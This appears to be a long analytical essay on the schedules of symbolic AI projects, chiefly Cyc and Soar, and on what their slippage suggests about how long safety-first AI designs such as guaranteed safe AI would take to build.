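# What long-running symbolic AI projects show about how long a safety-first AI design would take

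## Schedules, slippage and what counts as finished

Symbolic artificial intelligence (symbolic AI) is the branch of AI in which people encode knowledge as explicit symbols, facts and rules that other people can read. The strongest general-purpose systems today are instead neural networks, which acquire their abilities by adjusting vast numbers of internal weights to fit data. Four largely symbolic projects have run for many years with the aim of developing general intelligence or a theory of it. Cyc, a hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, dates from 1984. ACT-R and Soar, which model how a mind is organised, date from the late 1970s and early 1980s. OpenCog, an open-source effort, published a roadmap with dates in 2011. None of the four has produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do.

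Like the older symbolic AI projects, some proposals for safe AI would build systems slowly and deliberately, from parts that people understand. Anyone weighing such a proposal needs some idea of how long the work would take. The older projects can help with that only if it is clear what each one promised, by what date, and what would have counted as done.

### Rules, memories and readable parts

The basic unit of many symbolic systems is the if-then rule. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes two that a mobile robot might use. The distance rule adds the mark "close-enough-for-pickup" to the robot's working memory if an object is within 8 inches. The movement rule proposes moving forward when the goal is to pick up an object, the robot sees and faces the object, nothing stands in between, and the mark is absent. Suppose a cup is 20 inches away and the movement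 rule's other conditions hold. The mark is absent, so the movement rule adds its proposal to memory, and Soar selects the move because there is no rival proposal. Once the robot comes within 8 inches, the distance rule adds the mark and Soar withdraws the proposal. An engineer who sees the robot stop too far from the cup can find the 8-inch limit in the distance rule and change it.

Rules of this kind are knowledge, which changes from task to task. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support every kind of thinking, to which people or the system itself add knowledge. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare it to a building, whose foundation, roof and rooms are permanent while the furniture can be replaced. In the robot example, the architecture is the machinery that matches rules against memory and chooses among proposals,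 and the two rules are knowledge added to it.

Few of these systems are purely symbolic. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) surveyed 84 architectures and classed both Soar and ACT-R as hybrids because they combine symbols with numerical quantities such as activation values. They also note that a symbolic architecture needs a great deal of work to create its initial knowledge base, but is fully functional once that work is done. A neural network is easier to design, but it has to be trained before it does anything useful, and its knowledge is hard to read because it is spread across the network.

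That readability is what attracts people who want safe AI. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, puts rule-based systems among those that people can interpret before they run, since the rules are legible and fully determine behaviour on every input. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, stress the other end of the process. If a system holds that countries have borders and that Andorra is a country, it can deduce that Andorra has borders, and a person can afterwards inspect each step and the source of each fact behind it. Logic-based systems also lend themselves to formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, as MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) points out. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works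 on AI safety.)

Three sources give reasons to discount this appeal somewhat. MIRI itself questions whether the advantage lasts as systems grow. It says that 200 rules may be easier to follow than a statistical model with 200 nodes, but that it is much less obvious the same holds at 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. Yang, though sympathetic to symbolic components, considers it intractable to build by hand a symbolic system as broad as a modern language model, and cites Cyc as the evidence. *AI's Euclid's Elements Moment* (2025), which proposes building AGI as a formal logical system, concedes that the most verifiable models are currently the least powerful.

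### Designs that put safety first

A safety-first architecture is an AI design chosen because its builders can understand or prove its safety before they run it, even if it takes longer to build. The clearest example is "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give such an assurance because testers may miss serious faults. Their example is ChatGPT, which its developers evaluated for months before its release, but whose safeguards users got round within a day.

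Researchers disagree about how much assurance is enough. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, distinguishes AGI that merely turns out to be safe from AGI that humanity was very confident beforehand would be safe, and insists on the second. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also accepts weaker forms of assurance, such as estimates of an upper bound on harm that converge as computing power grows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system. These differences affect any estimate of how long the work would take, since a proof about one module is a smaller job than a proof about the whole system.

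People usually expect a safety-first design to take longer because builders must write extra code, run extra tests and forgo some of the fastest ways of working, as Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. *Affirmative safety* (2024) favours such designs but acknowledges that they may need more time or resources than the alternatives.

The delay would affect developers' incentives as well as their plans. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use the term "safety tax" for whatever developers must give up to make a system safe, and observe that a higher tax gives them more incentive to skip it. They also make clear that "safety by design" and symbolic AI overlap but are not the same. Most safety-by-design approaches either avoid neural networks or depart a long way from the standard method of training them, but the one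 they examine, Scientist AI, keeps the networks and changes what they learn to do. A schedule from the history of symbolic AI therefore applies to a safety-first project only to the extent that the work is similar.

### Goals with dates, goals without dates, and programmes with no end

A project can be called late only if it has a due date and a completion criterion, a stated test of whether it has reached its goal. *Developing a Milestone History Monitor* (2008), a guide for managers of government projects from the Tasmanian Department of Premier and Cabinet, compares a milestone to a toggle switch because it is either complete or not. A signed lease meets this standard, but "human-level intelligence" does not unless someone also specifies which tasks the machine must perform and how well.

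Cyc's 1985 plan and OpenCog's 2011 roadmap both attached dates to their goals, however loosely defined. Soar has a goal but no date. Laird describes its purpose as building agents "whose cognitive characteristics and capabilities approach those found in humans", and "approach" sets no threshold for when the work is finished. ACT-R is even less like an engineering project with a schedule. Its users build models of memory, attention and problem solving and compare them with human reaction times and error rates, and such a theory can keep improving for as long as psychologists run experiments. According to *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (2007), Allen Newell, one of Soar's founders, defended cognitive architectures as theories that develop over time, so that one failed prediction does not refute them, an idea he borrowed from the philosopher of science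 Imre Lakatos.

A project's ambition is a poor guide to which description fits it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list both Soar and ACT-R among the few architectures that explicitly pursue AGI, and Soar is also an attempt at Newell's unified theory of cognition. Whether a project's delay can be measured depends on whether anyone published a target date.

Slippage is the amount by which a forecast completion date moves later as time passes, so only a project with a target date can have any. We can count how many years Soar has been running, but we can't calculate its slippage because it has no promised completion date. An outsider could guess what date the founders had in mind, but the result would depend on that guess.

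Even a project with recorded dates can have to be left out of the comparison if it pivoted, meaning that a change of goal, method or customer replaced its original target. If a team sets out to build a general reasoner and later sells a scheduling tool, the tool's delivery date is no evidence of when the reasoner would have been ready.

### Plotting forecasts against the calendar

Project managers can track slippage on a chart with the date of each forecast on the horizontal axis and the predicted completion date on the vertical axis. *Milestone Trend Analysis (MTA)*, a help page from the business-software company SAP, explains that the line stays flat while the project runs to plan, rises when there is a delay and falls when the work is ahead. A diagonal marks the points where the two dates are equal, and the project should be finished when the forecast line meets it.

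A hypothetical project begins in 2000, and its team forecasts the completion date three times. The forecast horizon is the time between the day of a forecast and the completion date it gives.

| Forecast made | Completion date given | Forecast horizon | Slippage since first forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2010 | 10 years | none |
| 2005 | 2013 | 8 years | 3 years |
| 2010 | 2016 | 6 years | 6 years |

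Over ten years the completion date slipped by six, so the line has a slope of 0.6, and each year of work brought the end only 0.4 years closer. If that continued, the ten years planned at the outset would take 10/0.4 = 25 years, and the project would finish in 2025, nine years after its latest official date. In general, a project first expected to take H years, with a steady slope s below 1, takes H/(1 − s) years in all. A slope of 0 gives H, the original plan. At a slope of 1, the completion date slips by a year for every year worked, so the team is always H years from finishing, and the line runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it. If the slope is above 1, the expected time remaining grows as the team works.

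When the slope is steep, a small change in one forecast greatly changes the formula's result. If the 2010 forecast had been 2018 instead of 2016, the slope from first forecast to last would be 0.8 and the projected total would be 10/0.2 = 50 years. That two-year change would move the projected completion date 25 years later, to 2050. Long AI projects may publish only two or three dates in their whole history, so the slope is better read as a description of what has happened so far than as a prediction.

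The James Webb Space Telescope shows how much a project's finish date can differ from the trend in its forecasts. *JWST Delays*, a page on the explain xkcd wiki about the webcomic xkcd, tabulates the planned launch dates. In 1997 the launch was planned for 2007. The forecasts made in 2003, 2005 and 2006 were for 2011, 2013 and 2014, so the launch stayed eight years away and the slope was exactly 1, a year of delay for each year that passed. A reader with only those three forecasts might have concluded that the telescope would never launch. In 2018 the comic's creator, Randall Munroe, fitted a line to the whole series. Its slope was about two-thirds, which implied a launch in late 2026. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, fourteen years after the first planned date and about five years before the date the line implied.

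The Tasmanian Department of Premier and Cabinet describes a similar shape as typical of very innovative projects, which often begin with over-optimistic plans and settle down after some time. But a telescope project settles because engineers run out of unknowns, and it is clear when the telescope is finished. The schedule of a project to build general intelligence is supposed to help show whether the project ever reaches that stage, so the late flattening cannot be assumed.

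The chart tracks only time, as the Tasmanian guide warns, and doesn't show changes in cost or quality, so a team can keep its line flat by accepting a worse result. A flat line may also mean that nobody has reviewed the date. A project that publishes only one forecast gives a single point, which can't show a trend. Once the forecast date has passed, though, the slippage is at least the time since then. If the invented project were still unfinished in 2026, it would be at least 16 years behind its first forecast, even if its managers had never announced a delay.

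### Unfinished projects as lower bounds

A project that has run for 40 years without meeting its completion criterion needs more than 40 years in total, but its running time alone doesn't show whether it needs 41 or 400. Medical statisticians routinely handle records like this, which they call right-censored data. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) gives the standard case of a patient who has not relapsed by the time a study closes. The time observed for that patient underestimates the true time to relapse.

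Leaving out unfinished projects, or counting them as if they had finished today, makes projects look quicker than they are. Suppose one project finished after 12 years and two others are still unfinished after 30 and 40. Leaving out the unfinished pair gives an average of 12 years. Counting them as if they had finished today gives (12 + 30 + 40)/3, or about 27 years. The true average is higher, because both unfinished projects will take longer than the years counted so far, and the data set no upper limit on it.

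Even the lower bound assumes that the project would eventually finish. Clark and colleagues state the same assumption for their patients, but it is less safe for AI projects, because a method may be unable to produce general intelligence however long the work continues. They add that the standard calculations hold only if the reason a case stops being followed is unrelated to how it would have turned out. Patients who leave a trial because they are getting worse violate that condition, and AI teams that pivot because the original goal has come to look out of reach very probably do too. Treating the year of the pivot as a neutral cut-off would then make the abandoned method look more promising than it was.

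The elapsed time can also be uncertain. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found explicit start and end dates for only a few of their 84 architectures and reconstructed the rest from publications and online activity. They counted a project as active if it had published a paper, updated its website or changed its code within the past year. Forty-nine met that standard in 2016, but a yearly website update is weak evidence that anyone was still working towards the original goal.

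## Cyc, 1984 to the present

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began Cyc in 1984 after two of his earlier programs had stopped making new discoveries. The Automated Mathematician, from 1976, started with 115 concepts in set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for combining them. It got as far as the natural numbers and the primes, then got stuck on trivial arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. It won a war-game tournament in 1981 with a good deal of help from Lenat, but eventually it too stopped finding anything new. Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long and hostile history of the project, traces Lenat's plan to these disappointments. Lenat concluded that people don't run out of ideas in this way because they know a vast number of ordinary things and can draw analogies between them, and that somebody would have to give a machine the same knowledge.

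### Priming the pump

Lenat liked to compare building Cyc to priming a water pump. People would first enter common sense by hand, one statement at a time. Once Cyc knew enough to understand ordinary text, it could learn by reading and by talking to people, and it would learn faster as it knew more. When it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run experiments to learn more. Nearly all the human labour falls in the first stage of manual entry, so the project's length depends on how much Cyc must know before it can learn from reading and conversation.

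Lenat (1995) argued in *CYC* that a program needs some knowledge of the world before it can learn by reading. If the police arrested the demonstrators because "they" feared violence, "they" are the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" are the demonstrators. The grammar is identical in both sentences, so a reader has to know a little about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. He thought machine learning had the same problem, since "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows".

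In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) illustrated the hand-coding with a three-sentence encyclopedia entry on coke, the fuel. They first recorded the stated facts, such as that coke is grey, porous and mostly carbon, and moved each fact up to the most general concept for which it held. Then they added the assumptions the entry left unstated, such as that each half of a split piece of coke is still a piece of coke, and that nobody would make coke out of coal unless the coke were worth more. Finally, they asked Cyc questions that a reader of the entry should be able to answer, and added the missing fact or method whenever it failed.

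Cyc's language, CycL, looks like this:

```
(#$implies
  (#$isa ?X #$CanadianProvince)
  (#$geopoliticalSubdivision #$Canada ?X))
```

The marks "#$" introduce a term in Cyc's vocabulary, and "?X" stands for anything. The assertion means that if something is a Canadian province, it is a political subdivision of Canada. If someone also enters that Manitoba is a Canadian province and then asks for Canada's subdivisions, Cyc will return Manitoba along with the two statements it used to derive the answer. Most assertions hold only by default and within a stated context. For example, Lenat notes that people can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery.

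### The plan of 1985

Lenat and his two co-authors planned to choose about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, as different from one another as possible, and treat each as they had treated coke. They expected this to take until 1988. From 1988 to 1993, a team of 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying the nearest existing entry and editing it. To enter Britannia metal, for instance, a worker would copy the entry for pewter and change the details that differed.

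Lenat and colleagues assumed that each person would enter one paragraph a day. Most of the articles are one paragraph long, so the job would take about 30,000 days, or 150 person-years at 200 working days a year. In the original paper, this figure, the best known in the plan, covers only the data enterers' work, though Liu takes it to cover both stages. It leaves out the most difficult work, which Lenat and colleagues were doing themselves and which included half of the common-sense knowledge. They warned that this part would go much more slowly, but gave no figure for it.

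A second estimate, supposedly from 1986, circulates in two versions. Both put the finished system at 250,000 rules, but one gives the effort as 350 person-years and the other as at least 1,000, "probably twice that". Neither version includes a calculation, and neither appears in the 1985 plan or the 1995 report. The smaller figure is more plausible. Fifty data enterers working from 1988 to 1993 would supply at most 300 person-years, leaving at least 50 for researchers. A total of 1,000 would need a hundred people for the whole decade, twice the largest team in the 1985 plan. "Probably twice that" would be 2,000 person-years, which is what Cyc had used by 2017, so the phrase may reflect hindsight. The 1985 estimate of 150 person-years is the only early one whose arithmetic can be checked.

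Lenat and colleagues were unusually frank about what would count as failure. In autumn 1985, each new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that after the first few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles, and they proposed to track it. They would rethink the entire project if the 400-article stage was out of reach after a few years, and do some serious replanning if they were nowhere near a complete encyclopedia after roughly a decade. An outsider could have checked their progress against these expectations, but Lenat's 1995 report, written when the decade was up, gives neither the number of articles encoded nor the rate at which new articles required new common-sense entries.

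The plan assumed that only labour was missing, and labour is fairly easy to schedule. The team wrote that AI researchers had for years understood enough about representation and inference to do the job, and that "no one has sat down and done it". Five years later, however, the team had replaced the representation it planned to use.

### The rewrite and the white space

The early Cyc stored its knowledge in frames, which work rather like index cards. Each concept has a card with labelled slots, so the card for coke might have a slot for colour and another for the processes that use it. Lenat notes that frames had no natural way to record "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", because a slot links only two things. He also lists beliefs, wishes, sentences such as "Every married person married someone", and remarks about other assertions as things frames handled badly. The team moved to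 an extended predicate calculus, a much more expressive language that can state all of these.

The team also changed how Cyc handled certainty and context. At first, each assertion carried a number for how certain it was. Dozens of people were making up these numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, so the fourth or fifth decimal place could decide which rule prevailed, even though nobody had any real basis for those digits. The team dropped the numbers, treated assertions as true by default, and had Cyc weigh arguments for and against a conclusion. They had also stored all assertions together, stripped of context as far as possible, and later had to build a way to tag each one with the contexts in which it held.

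The new language made reasoning slower, and Lenat gave up any guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that follows from its stored facts and rules. To recover speed, the programmers wrote specialised reasoning modules for particular kinds of problem. According to Liu, Cyc had two of these modules in 1986, 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. By 2007 the staff had noticed that the system ran faster with its most general reasoner switched off, and in 2010 they switched that reasoner off permanently.

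It is hard to say how long the rewrite delayed Cyc. Liu dates it to about 1990 and says that it undid some of the earlier progress. The published counts weakly support this. Lenat's team put the knowledge base at about a million assertions around 1990, and Lenat gave about the same figure in 1995. The later assertions were presumably better made, but anyone tracking only the total would have seen no growth in those five years.

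During the same years Lenat changed his mind about what to encode. He came to think that the valuable knowledge was what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it, and he spoke of moving from the black ink on the page to the white space around it. The 1985 method had included this knowledge all along, as the notes on coke show, so only the emphasis changed. The change still mattered a great deal for scheduling, because nobody can identify the last piece of common sense. Once the team stopped measuring itself against the encyclopedia, which has a last article, it had no natural place to stop.

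### Dates for the pump

*CYC* (Lenat and Guha, 1990), the project's midterm report, argued for "how and why the project might conclude at the end of this time", meaning the next five years. Liu reports that the team estimated its million assertions at about 0.1% of common sense, and thought Cyc would need between 10% and 50% before it could learn for itself. Reaching even the lower figure by 1995 would have required a hundredfold increase. In 1991 Lenat gave a lower threshold of 10 million facts, which he hoped to pass in 1994 or 1995. In 1995 he described the original aim as only a million axioms, a number the project had reached by then.

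Estimates of the number of concepts were no steadier. Liu infers from the rates in the 1985 plan that a finished Cyc would have about 50,000 concepts. By 1991 the team expected a million, partly because the computer scientist Alan Kay had multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reached a similar figure by assuming four new concepts an hour over 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21. But 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours, including sleep. At 16 waking hours a day, his method gives roughly half a million concepts. Rough guesses like these may agree only because people adjusted them to match.

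Lenat was more cautious in his 1995 report than later accounts suggest. He wrote that the project was moving towards the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and that his hopes for both over the next ten years were "very high". Liu instead says that Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning on its own within ten years. Lenat also recalled starting out with "little chance of success". In another essay the same year he was bolder and declared that general artificial intelligence was in sight, and press reports in 1997 and 1998 gave 2020 or 2025 as the date it would arrive.

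The most precise forecast came in 2001, when Cyc held about 1.5 million assertions. Lenat planned to release part of it as OpenCyc and let the public add knowledge over the internet. He predicted 10 million new assertions in 2002 and a total of 100 million by 2007, roughly what he thought a typical person knows. He expected Cyc to have learned everything humanity collectively knows by about 2011, and to learn more by experiment after that. To reach 100 million by 2007, the knowledge base had to double every year. By Liu's figures, it doubled about every six years and at that rate would pass 100 million around 2032.

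| Forecast made | What Lenat or his team expected | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A one-volume encyclopedia entered | 1993 | By 1995 the team reported axioms instead of articles |
| 1990 | Project concluded, with Cyc ready to learn by reading | 1995 | About a million axioms, entered by hand |
| 1995 | Language understanding and machine learning (a hope) | about 2005 | In 2006, about half of the sentences Cyc extracted from text were correct |
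| 2001 | 100 million assertions | 2007 | About 15 million in 2015 |
| 2001 | All of humanity's knowledge, then experiments | about 2011 | No autonomous reading or experiments |

Between 1990 and 1995, the forecast date for Cyc to learn by reading moved from 1995 to about 2005, slipping two years for each year that passed. This rate is unreliable because the second date was only a hope, but nothing in the later forecasts suggests that the slippage was slowing.

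In 2015 Lenat said the pump was 95% primed. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he explained a new commercial push by "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to be added belonged to special fields such as finance or oncology. Cyc may have been nearly done as a reference work on everyday life, but it was not a primed pump, because once primed it was supposed to add knowledge by itself. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described a process in which people check every axiom by hand before it goes in.

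### Who paid for it

Cyc was too large a project for any university department. In 1982, a group of American technology companies worried about Japanese competition set up a research consortium called the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Its members included Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, and according to Stanford Magazine they had plenty of cash for long-term work. Lenat moved to Austin in 1984 to join MCC. For ten years he had no customers to please and little need to publish.

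That ended when Cyc left MCC at the end of 1994 and became a company, Cycorp. It won its first large government contract in 1996, and from then until 2005 about half its revenue came from American government agencies. Cyc had cost $60 million by 2002, of which the military had provided $25 million. After the attacks of September 2001, much of the work concerned terrorism. One product, the Terrorism Knowledge Base, held more than 200,000 assertions on some 2,000 people and 700 groups before it closed in 2008. By Liu's account, the company's revenue has come entirely from commercial work since 2016.

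Lenat acknowledged the drawback of this arrangement, estimating in 2005 that perhaps half of Cycorp's funding pushed the project in the direction it needed to go. If he was right, much of the four decades since 1984 went to other people's problems, and the project's age overstates the effort spent on its original goal. But the contracts also kept the project going, while many better-funded AI ventures from the 1980s disappeared.

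Cycorp sold software to commercial customers, but for narrow uses. MIT Technology Review described a system at the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and was meant to return the right patients and its reasons for choosing them. Users of an earlier version typed a constrained kind of English and then clicked on the fragments that matched their meaning. Banks, an oil company and a chip foundry bought systems for monitoring or troubleshooting. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Cycorp's speaker called the firm "the last surviving large expert system company". Expert systems apply hand-written rules to a specialist's problem, and Lenat had set out in 1984 to get beyond them because they broke down outside their narrow fields.

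The customers changed in 1996 and again around 2016, and the daily work changed with them, but Lenat kept the same goal until his death in 2023. Whether this counts as a pivot depends on whether one looks at the work or the goal. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017 and closed a version for researchers in 2019. In 2025 it was still selling Cyc as an alternative to neural networks. Liu wrote to ask how large the knowledge base was, who now ran the company and whether Cyc had ever taken a public benchmark, but got no reply.

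### Thirty million of what?

The headline totals for Cyc's first four decades are about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Some of these figures are consistent with each other. Lenat counted 100 person-years up to 1995. To reach 2,000 by 2022, the company would have needed about 70 full-time staff from 1995 onward, and it reported having 50 to 200. Two hundred million dollars over 2,000 person-years is $100,000 per person-year, a plausible average for skilled staff over that period.

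Lenat put the time needed to write a rule at about 80 minutes, including interviewing experts beforehand and debugging afterwards. At that rate, 30 million rules would take 40 million hours, or 20,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each. Cycorp spent a tenth of that on its 30 million assertions, or eight minutes each. There was already a similar gap in 1995, when Cyc had a million axioms that had taken 100 person-years, or 12 minutes each. At 80 minutes each, the same labour would have produced only 150,000.

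So most of the entries cannot be rules that took 80 minutes each to write. Some are simple facts, and a lightly trained analyst could add up to 100 of those an hour to the Terrorism Knowledge Base. Suppose every entry in Cyc was either an 80-minute rule or a fact entered at that pace. Then 2,000 person-years would be enough for about 2.8 million rules and 27 million facts. The real mixture is certainly messier, and software may have generated some of the entries, but the estimate gives a rough idea of how few could be rules that took this long to write.

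Lenat called the number of assertions a red herring. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. Recording that surgeons are rarely masons, that doctors are rarely plumbers, and so on for every pair would have taken about a million rules. His team instead conveyed the same information with a thousand statements such as "Surgeons are doctors" and a single rule that two occupations are more or less separate unless one is a kind of the other. A better-designed knowledge base can therefore be smaller, and a jump in the count may only mean that someone loaded a table of names.

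This makes the cost per assertion a nearly meaningless measure of difficulty. Liu puts it at about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and $0.70 after 2015, and wonders whether the fall means the pump had begun to work. These rates don't match his totals. Dividing $200 million by 30 million assertions gives $6.70, more than either rate, and the $60 million spent by 2002 comes to about $40 for each of the 1.5 million assertions Cyc held in 2001. Liu's other explanation for the fall seems more likely: writing down a customer's existing business rules is easier than working out how people think about fruit and vegetables.

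One piece of evidence bears on whether broad knowledge saves work later. In 2019 Lenat said that the Cleveland project had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in its knowledge base before the project. If that is right, the existing knowledge helped. But Lenat was describing his own product, and nobody has published a comparison with a system built from scratch for the clinic.

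### The case for Cyc, and the replies

In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus argued that an AI must be able to reason explicitly if people are to trust it. They listed 16 abilities it would need, including explaining its conclusions, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of context. They said Cyc already had many of these to some degree, but did not claim it was about to become generally intelligent. They conceded that language models such as ChatGPT were often better than Cyc at understanding ordinary English, and proposed a combined system in which the language model would translate text into CycL and Cyc would check what followed from it.

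This is a considerable retreat from the original plan, in which common sense would enable Cyc to read. Forty years on, Lenat was looking to a neural network to do the reading, and such networks had learned to read without hand-coded knowledge. Language models now routinely handle his example of the police and demonstrators. There can still be a case for explicit reasoning, because a system that reads well may be unable to show why anyone should believe its answers. But the case is now for using Cyc to check other systems, which is a smaller role than Lenat set out to give it.

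In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat that a useful AI must somehow have a lot of knowledge about the world built in. Cyc's schedule depended on the separate question of how to build that knowledge in.

The economist Robin Hanson defended the project more warmly in a 2008 blog post, "I Heart CYC". He accepted Lenat's view that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He allowed that critics could dispute many of Cyc's design choices, but argued that a project of that size has to start somewhere and that no other source came close to its knowledge base in size, scope and integration. He expected serious builders of AI to want to import Cyc's knowledge even if they rejected its architecture. Yudkowsky replied that storing English words in logical structures is not the same as knowing what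 they stand for. His test was to replace every name in the system with a meaningless symbol and see what it could still do. He thought Cyc would be left with a little arithmetic and logic and nothing about the real world.

Yudkowsky's test is harsher than it looks, because the links between symbols carry some information whatever the symbols are called. Hanson's prediction is easier to judge, because for years outsiders could get much of Cyc for free or under a research licence. Liu looked for uses of the free and research versions and found almost no substantial ones. This may be partly because a trained specialist could need several minutes just to choose the right context for a new assertion. In any case, today's leading systems got their knowledge from text.

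Cycorp's secrecy makes the claim of trustworthiness hard to assess. Eight years before Marcus wrote with Lenat, he and a colleague complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do, and that even individual examples of its common-sense reasoning were scarce. Former employees writing anonymously online praised the company's intellectual culture and the engineering behind its large-scale reasoning, but some said that much of what customers saw came from algorithms that programmers had built by hand for each project, at times the night before a demonstration. Liu rightly treats these accounts as unverified rumour. If they are even partly true, the chain of reasons that Cyc prints beside an answer would sometimes rest on code written to produce that answer.

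Liu concludes that Cyc has failed. That is plainly right for general intelligence, and also right for the narrower goal of learning by reading. But the secrecy that shields Cyc from criticism could also have hidden a good internal result, so Liu's conclusion is safest for the goals that Lenat announced in public. In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler that lacked hand-coded common sense, and answered, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically."

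## Soar, an architecture with no finishing date

Soar's builders worked mainly on mechanisms for using knowledge, whereas Cyc's builders spent most of their labour on the knowledge itself. Laird (2005), in *Research in Architectural Approaches to the Integration of Empirical, Analytic, and Episodic Learning*, traces the project back to the General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1960s. It could solve a dozen different problems, but used the same method for all of them. In the early 1980s John Laird, then Newell's student, set out to build a system that would use whichever method suited its knowledge of the task. Paul Rosenbloom, another student of Newell's, contributed the ideas behind its learning mechanism. The first version was running by mid-1982.

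### From a tie to a new rule

Soar works in a repeating decision cycle. It takes in new perceptions, then fires in parallel every rule that matches the contents of its working memory. As in the earlier robot example, rules add facts and propose actions, which Soar's designers call operators. Other rules add preferences among the proposals. One rule's result can make another rule match, so rules keep firing in waves until there is nothing left to add. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules carry it out, and Soar sends any commands to the outside world.

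*A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) uses the example of a rookie baseball pitcher facing a left-handed batter. One rule proposes a curve ball to any batter, and another proposes a fastball to left-handers. If a third rule prefers the curve ball, Soar selects it. Without that rule, the proposals tie and the fixed procedure can't choose between them. This is an impasse, and Soar responds by creating a subgoal to break the tie.

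Soar pursues the subgoal with the same decision cycle but different rules. Lehman and colleagues gave their pitcher rules for consulting his memory. Soar copies features of the present situation into the subgoal one at a time, in random order. Once it has copied both the left-handed batter and the windy weather, those two features match a stored memory of an earlier game in which a fastball led to a home run. Another rule makes Soar prefer the tied pitch that did not have that result. Soar then selects the curve ball and removes the subgoal.

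Soar then stores the result as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that led to the answer and finds which features of the original situation they used. These become the new rule's conditions: if both pitches are on offer, the batter is left-handed and the weather is windy, prefer the curve ball. The rule leaves out the number of balls and strikes because no step in the reasoning depended on it. The next time the pitcher faces these conditions, the rule fires and no tie arises.

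Anyone can read the new rule, but it rests on a single home run, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that a rule learned this way may be too general. Chunking keeps the conclusion and leaves out the memory that led to it, so an engineer who looked only at the rule would not see how little evidence supported it. So even when people can read every part of a system, they may need a record of how it learned each part before they can judge it.

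### The goal and the missing parts

In *Soar*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) stated their goal as a system that could work on the full range of tasks, from the routine to extremely difficult open-ended problems, use all the problem-solving methods and representations those tasks require, and learn about every aspect of the tasks and its own performance. They set no date for achieving this. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell added a scientific goal. He offered Soar as an example of a single theory covering all of human thought, while recognising that it fell short in many ways. The Soar project's website still gives the engineering goal in nearly the same words as in 1987, with interaction with the outside world added, and describes it as what the team "ultimately" intends to achieve.

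The 1987 paper lists "major aspects still missing" from Soar, and this list is the closest thing to a schedule. The table compares it with later work and with Laird's 2022 description of Soar.

| Missing in 1987 | Later work | Position in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with an external environment | Robots and a flight simulator, from the late 1980s | Working on more than 20 kinds of real robot |
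| Deliberate planning | Looking ahead inside subgoals | Working |
| Learning new tasks automatically | Instructo-Soar (1993), then Rosie (from 2011) | Partial, with a human instructor |
| Creating new representations | Some progress through Rosie | Unable to form new abstract concepts alone |
| More varieties of learning | Instruction (1993), reinforcement and episodic learning (by 2005) | Partial |
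| Recovering from over-general rules | IMPROV (1995), which corrects wrong beliefs about actions | New version of chunking designed to avoid such rules |

Newell and colleagues also expected most missing mechanisms to fit into Soar "without major extension", though they allowed that any of them might force a change to the architecture. Learning from instruction fit as expected, since Instructo-Soar was knowledge added to the existing machinery. But to let Soar interact with the outside world, through a robot arm and a flight simulator, researchers had to make significant changes to how it kept its internal picture consistent with what it perceived.

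Learning needed even more new machinery. For about two decades chunking was Soar's only built-in way to learn, partly because the team wanted as few separate mechanisms as possible. The researchers concluded that chunking was not enough, and in 2002 they began adding other ways to learn. By 2005 they had added reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to reward, and episodic memory, which stores snapshots of past situations. They then added semantic memory, which stores general facts, and a system for spatial and visual reasoning. The earliest papers Laird cites on these two date from 2006 and 2007.

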